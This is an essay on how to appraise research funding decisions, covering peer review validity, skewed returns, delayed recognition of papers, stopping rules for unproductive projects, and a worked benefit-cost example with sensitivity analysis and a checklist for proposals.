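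Panels turn down most proposals, and neither analysis measures those decisions. In *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, Lindner and Nakamura (2015) explain why funded grants are a poor test of the scores. These grants cover a narrow range of scores, the few with worse scores got money for special reasons, and the NIH often has applicants fix the problems that reviewers found. Li and Agha's data fit this explanation. About 1 percent of their grants had scores worse than 50 but were funded by programme officers anyway, and these did better than their scores would suggest.

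Panels may also lose information when they average their scores. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal 6, 6 and 6 out of 10 and give another 10, 5 and 2. The first has the higher average, but only the second has a reviewer who thinks it outstanding. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, argue that averaging works against novel ideas, because reviewers seldom agree that a novel idea is good. A funder could set aside part of its budget for proposals that divide the panel.

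### Money that pays off in another field

Reviewers also have to guess where a result will be useful. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) measured how often NIH money leads to patents on a different disease from the one it was meant for.

One study divided NIH spending into research areas, each defined by a disease, a scientific topic and a year. Comparing areas directly would be misleading, since the agency may spend more where a breakthrough already looks likely. The study instead looked at applications within 25 places of the funding cut-off and assumed that each area would normally win half of them. It counted an area that won more than half as having received a windfall. This method works only if rank near the cut-off is close to random. That seems to be the case, because among the funded grants in this band, a better rank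 had no detectable relation to later papers, patents or approved drugs.

Azoulay and colleagues estimated that an extra 10 million dollars of public money for a research area led to about 2.7 more private-sector patents, after allowing for company research that the money might have displaced. When they split the effect by disease, the same amount produced about 1.4 patents mainly concerned with the intended disease and 2.2 mainly concerned with others. These estimates are rough (the 95 percent interval for the 2.7 runs from about 0 to 5.3), and they don't add up exactly because each was calculated separately.

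Such spillovers are common because many diseases involve the same biology. A study of how cells divide in frog embryos, funded by the National Cancer Institute, might help people who work on tissue repair. A cancer charity that counted only cancer patents would miss more than half of what its money produced.

### A few projects earn most of the return

Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined the returns on several sets of inventions. In each set, the top 10 percent of inventions earned between 48 and 93 percent of the total returns.

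This makes small programmes very hard to judge. Suppose one project in a hundred returns 300 times its cost and the other 99 return nothing. The average return is 3 dollars per dollar, which is excellent, but most small funders would never see it:

| Projects funded | Chance that none of them succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

Funding more projects makes the actual return more likely to be close to the expected return, though it doesn't raise the expected return per dollar. A foundation that can afford only ten projects could pool its money with other funders, or accept that probably none of them will pay off.

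Funding a very large number of projects reduces risk less when returns are very uneven. In an ordinary portfolio, a hundred times as many projects makes the average return ten times less variable. The improvement is much smaller if returns follow a Pareto distribution, the usual model for outcomes this uneven. If the top 10 percent of projects earn a share S of the total, a hundred times as many projects reduces the variability only by a factor of 1/S², which is about 4.3 when S is 48 percent and 1.2 when S is 93 percent. Scherer and Harhoff likewise conclude that a funder can't diversify most of this risk away.

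They also conclude that a programme with many failures may still be a good one, and that evaluators should concentrate on its few large successes. That is sensible, but it could be used to excuse a programme that has only failures. A funder can guard against this by stating the expected success rate at the start. If the programme in the example were as good as promised, the chance of 300 completed projects producing no successes would be only 5 percent.

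### Number theory, lizard venom and ignored papers

Number theory is a famous example of research that paid off late. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike use for it. In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman built the RSA cipher on a theorem that Leonhard Euler had published in 1763.

A small example shows how RSA encryption works. The recipient picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send the message 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to a secret exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Euler's theorem guarantees that this works, because 3 × 7 is one more than a multiple of (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), which is 20. To find the secret exponent, an eavesdropper would have to split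 33 into its primes, which is easy for a number this small but very hard when each prime has hundreds of digits.

But this payoff would not have justified paying Euler. At a 3 percent discount rate, a pound due 214 years later is worth less than a fifth of a penny. The theorem also has a short proof, so mathematicians in the 1970s could probably have supplied it when they needed it. The better argument for funding number theory is that people had to know the subject well enough to see this use for it.

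In 1992 John Eng, a doctor at a veterans' hospital in New York, reported that the venom of the Gila monster, a North American lizard, contained a hormone called exendin-4. It prompts the pancreas to release insulin, as the human hormone GLP-1 does, but lasts much longer in the body. Thirteen years later, in 2005, US regulators approved a synthetic version, exenatide, for diabetes. Chemists based liraglutide, which reached American patients in 2010, and later semaglutide (Ozempic) on the human hormone instead. The venom research may therefore have brought this class of drugs forward by about five years, or somewhat more if exenatide's success encouraged the development of the others.

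Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for late recognition systematically in 22 million papers. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that hardly anyone cites for years and many people then cite. To score a paper, they draw a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year, and measure how far the actual count falls below the line on the way:

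B = sum over t from 0 to the best year of (ℓ(t) − c(t)) / max(1, c(t))

Here c(t) is the number of citations in year t and ℓ(t) is the height of the line. If a paper gets no citations for 20 years and then 40 in year 20, its score is 380, which is enough to rank in the top 1,000. A paper whose citations rise in a straight line scores 0.

| Paper | Published | Citations took off |
|---|---|---|
| Karl Pearson on fitting lines and planes to data | 1901 | 2002 |
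| Herbert Freundlich on adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 |
| Edwin Wilson on estimating a proportion | 1927 | 1999 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics | 1935 | 1994 |
| William Hummers and Richard Offeman on making graphitic oxide | 1958 | 2007 |

The late citations usually come from other disciplines, which supplied at least three-quarters of all citations for about 80 percent of the top 1,000 papers. Hummers and Offeman's recipe for graphitic oxide, for example, became popular once researchers wanted the oxide for making graphene, a layer of carbon one atom thick.

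How rare such papers are depends on the definition. Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield put the figure at 1.3 per 10,000, according to *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets*. Ke and colleagues call late recognition "not exceptional" because they found no gap between sleeping beauties and other papers in their scores for delayed recognition. Extreme cases are still very rare, with the top 1,000 making up about one paper in 22,000. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), Anthony van Raan reports that a deeply ignored paper's chance of gaining recognition falls rapidly the longer it is ignored.

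Citations are also a poor guide to when people began using an idea. Statisticians used Pearson's method, now called principal component analysis, for decades before 2002 without citing him much. Keeping an ignored paper costs almost nothing, whereas continuing a project takes money every year. Sleeping beauties are therefore a good reason to publish and preserve results that nobody wants yet, but a much weaker reason to keep funding a project that has produced none.

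### Why a list of winners proves little

Supporters of a struggling project often point to great successes that also struggled. These examples leave out the struggling projects that failed, so a funder can't use them alone to estimate how often such projects succeed.

Suppose 5 percent of projects eventually succeed, and half of the successes and 95 percent of the failures show no results in their first ten years. Out of 1,000 projects, 25 successes and about 900 failures will have no results at year ten. A project without results at that point therefore has a 2.7 percent chance of success, about half its initial chance, even though half of all successful projects were once in the same position. Judging its chances from the successes alone is survivorship bias, because it leaves out the failures that also had no results and are no longer visible.

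The best way to avoid studying only the successes is to follow every project from the start, as Li, Azoulay and Sampat did when they traced NIH grants forward to patents.

Other researchers start from important products and trace every contribution back. This avoids picking out the research with the best story, but three well-known studies that did it disagree:

| Study | Starting point | How far back | Share credited to research without a practical aim |
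|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 weapon systems | To 1945 | 0.3% of 710 research events |
| TRACES | 5 civilian innovations | Several decades | About 70% of key events |
| Comroe and Dripps | 10 advances in heart and lung medicine | No fixed limit | 41% of 529 key papers |

For the Department of Defense's *Project Hindsight* (1969), military and civilian engineers compared each weapon with the one it replaced and traced the origins of whatever was new. The National Science Foundation, which pays for research with no set purpose, responded with *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), a study of five innovations, including the video tape recorder and the contraceptive pill. In 1976 the physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps counted the papers that doctors had needed for advances such as open-heart surgery.

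The time limit explains part of the disagreement. The Hindsight teams themselves found that results from undirected research could take 20 years or more to reach a weapon, compared with about nine for research aimed at a specific problem, so looking back only to 1945 left out much of the undirected work. However, a longer period isn't automatically sounder, according to a comparison in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019). Almost any product can be traced to basic science if the search goes back far enough.

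The results of such studies also depend on how they count. The Hindsight teams counted only what was new since the previous weapon, so they gave no credit to science that both weapons relied on. They also gave every event the same weight, even the transistor, one of the few basic-science events on their list. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine uses it as an example of how misleading equal weighting is. The Department of Defense acknowledged that the project had not examined the role of basic science. Comroe and Dripps's results depended heavily on their own judgement of which papers were essential. Jonathan Grant and colleagues tried to repeat their study in 2003 and concluded that the method was unreliable.

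None of the three studies can be used to estimate a success rate, because all of them start with products that worked. They show that research without a practical aim sometimes matters a great deal, but not how much of it a funder must pay for to get one useful result.

### When to stop a silent project

The success rate matters most when a funder has to decide whether to pay for another year. Suppose a project costs 10 a year and has a 30 percent chance of being feasible. If it is feasible, it succeeds at a rate of 10 percent a year, and success is worth 1,000 on the day it comes. If it isn't, it will never succeed, and the only sign of that is the continued lack of success.

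A feasible project stays silent for t years with probability exp(−0.1t), and an infeasible one always stays silent. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a project is feasible after t silent years is

q(t) = 0.3 × exp(−0.1t) / (0.3 × exp(−0.1t) + 0.7)

After ten years this is 0.110 / 0.810, or about 14 percent.

One more year brings a gain of 1,000 with probability 0.1 × q, so it is worth 100 × q and costs 10. The funder should continue while q is above 10 percent. Another year without the gain can only lower q, so if the next year isn't worth its cost, no later year will be either.

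The date is easiest to find with odds, the chance that the project is feasible divided by the chance that it isn't. The odds start at 0.3/0.7 and shrink by the factor exp(−0.1t). When q is 10 percent, the odds are 1/9, so the funder should stop when

(0.3 / 0.7) × exp(−0.1t) = 1/9

This gives exp(−0.1t) = 0.259, and t = −ln(0.259) / 0.1, or 13.5 years. In general, with a starting chance p, a success rate λ, a payoff V and a yearly cost c, the time to stop is

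T = (1 / λ) × ln[ (p / (1 − p)) × (λV − c) / c ]

If T is zero or negative, the project isn't worth starting. The table gives the expected result of different limits, without discounting.

| Stop after | Chance of success | Expected spending | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 11.8% | 47 | 71 |
| 10 years | 19.0% | 89 | 101 |
| 13.5 years | 22.2% | 117 | 106 |
| 20 years | 25.9% | 166 | 93 |
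| 30 years | 28.5% | 239 | 47 |

The exact stopping date matters little, since stopping at 10 years loses only 5 percent of the gain. But stopping at 5 years loses a third, and setting no limit can lose everything, because an infeasible project would keep costing 10 a year forever.

A funder should sometimes give a slower project less time. If the success rate is 5 percent a year instead of 10, the funder should stop sooner, after 10.8 years, because each year of funding is less likely to bring success. At 20 percent the funder should also stop sooner than at 10, after 10.5 years, because a feasible project would probably have succeeded by then. A larger payoff justifies more patience. If success is worth 5,000, the limit is about 30 years.

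The payoff must be valued as of the day of success. If the 1,000 arrives 20 years after a discovery, it is worth 549 on the day of the discovery at a 3 percent discount rate, and the funder should stop after 6.5 years. A long lag between discovery and use is therefore a reason to stop earlier.

### Telling slow work from failing work

Most projects give some evidence of progress, which changes the odds that they are feasible. Suppose the team names an obstacle in year 8 and promises to remove it by year 10. A team with a feasible project would succeed 60 percent of the time and one with an infeasible project 20 percent, so success triples the odds. The chance that the project is feasible then rises from 14 to 32 percent at year 10, and the funder should continue for up to another 14.5 years. If the team fails, the odds halve, the chance falls to 7 percent, and the funder should stop at once.

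A test is useful only if feasible and infeasible projects would do differently on it. Publishing a paper is a weak test, because failing teams publish too. These signs are more informative:

- **Costs fall because of the team's own work.** Each experiment or prototype costs less than the last. If it gets cheaper only because everyone's equipment is improving, that is a reason to wait.
- **Other researchers use the results.** They repeat the method, or build on it at their own expense. Someone should look outside the original field as well, since that is where so much of the use in Ke and colleagues' and Azoulay and colleagues' data came from.
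- **The team names obstacles and removes them.** The list should get shorter. A failing project often replaces each obstacle with a new one of the same size, and its finishing date stays ten years away.

Another bad sign is an effect that shrinks as the measurements improve, because a real effect should become clearer.

The funder should choose the tests of progress before the work begins and have someone outside the team judge the results. Once money depends on a particular sign of progress, the team has a reason to work on producing that sign instead of making progress.

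### Money already spent

After 13.5 years the project in the example has cost 135, but the rule does not use this figure because the money is gone whether or not the funder stops. Treating that spending as a reason to continue is the sunk-cost error. What the money bought still matters, because the years without results are evidence about the project's prospects and any finished work lowers the cost of what remains.

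People are most prone to keep funding a failing project when they chose it themselves. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw had business students divide research money between parts of a company. Students whose own earlier choice had turned out badly gave that part more money than students who had inherited the same bad result. A funder can therefore ask someone other than the project's original sponsor to decide whether it should continue.

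The opposite error is to stop good work too early, and frequent reviews make it likely. If each yearly review wrongly ends one in five of the remaining feasible projects, only about a third are left after five reviews. If one project in a hundred earns nearly all of a programme's return, the reviewers will probably have cancelled it by then.

Funders can reduce this risk by holding fewer reviews and timing them to match the tests. They can also pause a project cheaply instead of ending it. If a team can store its samples and records and keep one experienced person for a tenth of its usual annual cost, the funder can restart the work when a better tool arrives. A full stop is much harder to reverse, because the team disperses and its successors have to relearn what was never published.

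## A complete appraisal worked through with numbers

The example in this section is invented, including all its figures. A government is considering spending 50 million dollars a year for ten years on research into a new industrial process. The research has a 10 percent chance of success. If it succeeds, industry will start using the process in year 25, and the process will be worth 2 billion dollars a year to society indefinitely. If the research fails or never starts, somebody else will produce the same process in year 30.

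### The calculation line by line

The discount rate is 3 percent. Money flows evenly through each year, so the calculation uses the exponential form of discounting from the speed-up formula.

| Line | Working | Million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | 50 × (1 − exp(−0.3)) / 0.03 | 432 |
| Value of the process on the day it arrives | 2,000 / 0.03 | 66,667 |
| Value today if it arrives in year 25 | 66,667 × exp(−0.75) | 31,491 |
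| Value today if it arrives in year 30 | 66,667 × exp(−0.9) | 27,105 |
| Gain if the research succeeds | 31,491 − 27,105 | 4,386 |
| Expected gain | 10% × 4,386 | 439 |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 439 / 432 | 1.02 |

The government is paying for a one-in-ten chance of having the process from year 25 to year 30. After year 30 the outcome is the same with or without the investment, so any horizon of 30 years or more gives the same ratio. A ten-year horizon gives a ratio of zero because it ends before the benefits begin.

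The National Research Council's *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase Two)* (2007) recommends the same comparison for the US Department of Energy. It gives the example of a lighting programme that raises the chance of a moderate advance from 30 to 50 percent and the chance of a large one from zero to 10 percent. The expected benefit is 3,136 million dollars with the programme and 2,323 million without it. Industry and other countries would make some progress anyway, so the programme is worth 813 million, about a quarter of what it would seem to be worth if that progress were ignored.

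### Changing the discount rate

| Discount rate | Cost (million dollars) | Expected benefit (million dollars) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| 2% | 453 | 577 | 1.3 |
| 3% | 432 | 439 | 1.0 |
| 7% | 360 | 147 | 0.4 |

The programme roughly breaks even at the British government's 3 percent discount rate and falls well short at the 7 percent that American agencies use. Even with no discounting, the benefit-cost ratio is only 2, so showing that the programme is an outstanding investment requires changing something other than the discount rate.

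### Changing what would happen otherwise

If the programme gets credit for the whole process, as if nobody else would ever produce it, the expected benefit rises to 3,149 million dollars and the ratio to 7.3. An applicant could reach these figures without saying anything false about the process, by leaving out the rival in year 30.

The ratio depends heavily on when the rival would arrive. It is 0.42 if the rival would arrive in year 27 and 1.9 if in year 35. If there is a 10 percent chance that nobody else would ever develop the process, and a 90 percent chance that somebody would in year 30, the ratio is 1.6.

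Appraisers often have to rely on a convention for how much earlier a programme brought a technology to market. When a committee assessed the US Department of Energy's past research in 2001, it assumed that the department had brought each technology to market five years early, according to the National Academies' *Framework for the Study*. The committee found that the energy efficiency programmes had cost about 7 billion dollars and saved about 30 billion, according to Physics Today's *Energy research report*. Using the same five years for every technology stops programmes from choosing flattering figures, but the true figure must have varied a great deal between technologies.

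### A process that goes out of use

If industry uses the process for only 20 years, whenever it arrives, the programme adds use in years 25 to 30 but removes use in years 45 to 50. The expected gain is still 439 million dollars, the expected loss is 241 million, and the ratio falls to 0.46.

If instead a better technology replaces the process on a fixed date after year 30, the ratio stays at 1.02. A replacement in year 28 would leave only three years of use and a ratio of 0.63. An appraiser therefore needs to know why the process would go out of use as well as when, because the 20-year pattern applies to equipment that wears out and the fixed-date pattern applies to a process that a rival technology overtakes.

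### A wrong chance of success

The ratio is proportional to the chance of success, so it is 0.51 if the true chance is 5 percent and 2.0 if the true chance is 20 percent.

An appraisal should include the chance that somebody adopts the result as well as the chance that the research works, and adoption is often forgotten. The National Research Council treats these as separate risks, and warns that for fairly specific technologies the risk in the market may be larger than the risk in the laboratory. Its example is a better hydrogen fuelling station, which is of little use unless other people's work on fuel cells and hydrogen storage also succeeds. If the 10 percent in the invented programme covers only the laboratory, and industry would adopt half of the processes that work, the right figure is 5 percent.

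The opposite mistake is to count only complete success. Suppose the programme also has a 20 percent chance of producing a weaker process worth 500 million dollars a year, again five years early. That adds 219 million dollars to the expected benefit and raises the ratio to 1.5. The National Research Council likewise points out that a programme that misses an ambitious official target may still produce something valuable.

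Past programmes are a limited guide to the chance of success. If each programme had a 5 percent chance of success, 20 similar programmes would all fail 36 percent of the time. At a 10 percent chance, they would all fail 12 percent of the time, so 20 failures in a row would not rule out either rate.

### Starting a year later

If the government waits a year and nothing gets cheaper, the present value of the cost falls by 13 million dollars. The process would now arrive in year 26, but the rival would still arrive in year 30, so the expected benefit falls by 93 million and the ratio drops to 0.82. If the programme instead starts on time but finishes two years late, with no extra spending, the ratio drops to 0.59.

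Delay does much less harm if the whole field is slow. If the process would arrive in year 35 with the programme and year 40 without it, the ratio is 0.75, even though the benefit comes ten years later than planned.

### Stopping the failures early

Now suppose a review after three years stops half of the programmes that would fail and none that would succeed. Out of 100 such programmes, 90 would fail, and the review would stop 45 of them.

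The first three years cost 143 million dollars in present value, whatever the review finds. The other seven cost 289 million, but the government pays for them in only 55 cases out of 100. The expected cost is 143 + 0.55 × 289, or 302 million. The expected benefit is unchanged, so the benefit-cost ratio rises to 1.45, and the expected net gain rises from 7 million to 137 million.

Real reviews also stop some programmes that would have succeeded. In this example, the review is still better than no review as long as it stops fewer than about 32 percent of them.

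A programme that passes the review has an 18 percent chance of success and a benefit-cost ratio of 2.8, counting only the remaining costs. The ratio would rise to 1.5 by year three even if nobody had learned anything, because some of the costs have already been paid and no longer count. A higher ratio halfway through is therefore not evidence that the research is going well.

### How close the decision is

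A switching value is the figure at which a project stops being worth its cost. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works one out for an invented public service project with an initial cost of 2 million pounds, which could rise to 2.58 million before the project lost its value. The research programme has far less room for error. Without a review, it fails if any one of these is true:

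- The chance of success is below 9.8 percent.
- The process is worth less than 1.97 billion dollars a year.
- The rival would arrive less than 4.9 years after the programme's own result.
- The discount rate is above 3.07 percent.

A ratio of 1.02 does not settle the question, because nobody can estimate the chance of success of a 25-year research effort to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. With the review, the programme passes if the chance of success is above 6.8 percent, which is a more comfortable margin but still not a wide one.

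When a ratio is this close to 1, benefits that the appraiser left out can determine whether a programme is worth its cost. The National Research Council's method leaves out knowledge that a programme produces along the way. If the people trained and the results published were worth 20 cents for every dollar spent, the ratio would be 1.2. In another invented example, from HM Treasury, officials dealing with coastal pollution prefer an option with a ratio of 2.3 to options with ratios of 2.9 and 3.0, partly because it would give jobs to unemployed people. Such benefits are a legitimate reason to choose a project, but some suspicion is warranted when an applicant mentions them only after the ratio comes out badly.

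### Which assumptions matter most

A 10 percent change in any of the main figures moves the ratio by 7 to 10 percent, but some of the figures could be further off than others. The ranges below are judgements about what a careful appraiser might believe, and a different appraiser would choose somewhat different ones. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed.

| Assumption | Range | Ratio | Can anyone research it? |
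|---|---|---|---|
| When somebody else would do it | 2 years later to never | 0.42 to 7.3 | Partly: rivals and their plans, but "never" is a judgement |
| Chance of success | 2% to 20% | 0.20 to 2.0 | A little, from similar programmes; mostly a judgement |
| Yearly value of the process | 1 to 4 billion dollars | 0.51 to 2.0 | Yes, from the size of the market and the best alternative |
| Discount rate | 7% to 2% | 0.41 to 1.3 | Growth and market returns, yes; the weight on later welfare is a judgement, and officials usually have to follow a rule |
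| How long industry uses it | 20 years to indefinitely | 0.46 to 1.0 | Yes, from older technologies in the same industry |
| Programme's own delay | 2 years to none | 0.59 to 1.0 | Yes, from the schedules of finished programmes |
| Cost overrun | 66% to none | 0.61 to 1.0 | Yes, from the budgets of finished programmes |
| Review after three years | None to one that catches half the failures | 1.0 to 1.45 | The funder chooses it, though its accuracy is uncertain |

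The 66 percent overrun is the British Treasury's upper figure for unusual civil engineering projects, so it is probably too high for research. A research funder can usually set a fixed budget, and a programme in trouble is more likely to run late or fall short than to overspend.

The two assumptions at the top of the table matter most and are the hardest to research. A week spent phoning rival laboratories would probably improve this appraisal more than a month spent refining the cost estimate, which analysts are tempted to work on because they have invoices for it.

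### Changing several assumptions at once

Testing one assumption at a time doesn't show how errors combine. Suppose the chance of success is either 5 or 20 percent, the process is worth either 1 or 4 billion dollars a year, and the rival arrives either 2 or 10 years later, with the two values in each pair equally likely. If the three are independent, the eight possible combinations are equally likely. Their ratios range from 0.11 to 7.6, and four are below 1.

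The average ratio is 1.8, well above the 1.02 of the central case, because doubling a figure adds more than halving it takes away. The one combination in which everything goes well supplies more than half of the total. The average is the more relevant figure for a funder with many such programmes. A funder with only one has an even chance of backing something worth less than it cost, before counting the chance of about 90 percent that the research fails.

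When more than a handful of figures are uncertain, analysts use a computer to draw thousands of random combinations of values, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Milford, Henrion and colleagues (2021) apply it to portfolios of energy research, including the effects of one project on another. The result is only as reliable as the ranges used. If an applicant supplies them all, the average will come out high for the same reason the central estimate does.

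### A checklist for somebody else's proposal

Official claims need checking too. In the 1990s the US Department of Energy published a collection of research success stories. *Energy R&D*, a report by GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, found problems with the supporting analysis in 11 of 15 cases.

The best-known set of questions for research proposals is the *Heilmeier Catechism*, which DARPA, the American defence research agency, takes from George Heilmeier, its director in the 1970s. Its eight questions cover, among other things, what is new, who cares, what the work will cost and which mid-term and final "exams" will show success. None covers what would happen if the agency did nothing, so the checklist here begins with that. A doubtful answer is a reason to ask for better evidence and redo the calculation with a less generous figure before turning the proposal down.

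| Step | Question to ask | Answer that should cause doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Who else might do this, and when? | "Nobody", from someone who has not looked |
| Other money | Who would pay if this funder did not? | A partner that had already planned to |
| Lag | What has to happen between the result and its first use? | A single date, with no time for testing, approval or adoption |
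| Size | How much better is it than the best alternative likely to exist by then? | A comparison with what people use today |
| Who benefits | How much goes to the payer, and how much to others? | Sales revenue presented as the gain to society |
| Chance of success | What is the chance at each stage, including adoption? | One overall figure, or a figure for the laboratory only |
| Discounting | At what discount rate does the project break even? | It passes only at a rate that the applicant chose |
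| Timing | What would a year's delay lose? | "Everything", with no rival, deadline or dependent work named |
| Stopping | What result would end the project, when, and who would judge it? | Milestones that a failing project would also meet |
| Weakest point | Which assumption needs the smallest change to reverse the answer? | The applicant does not know |
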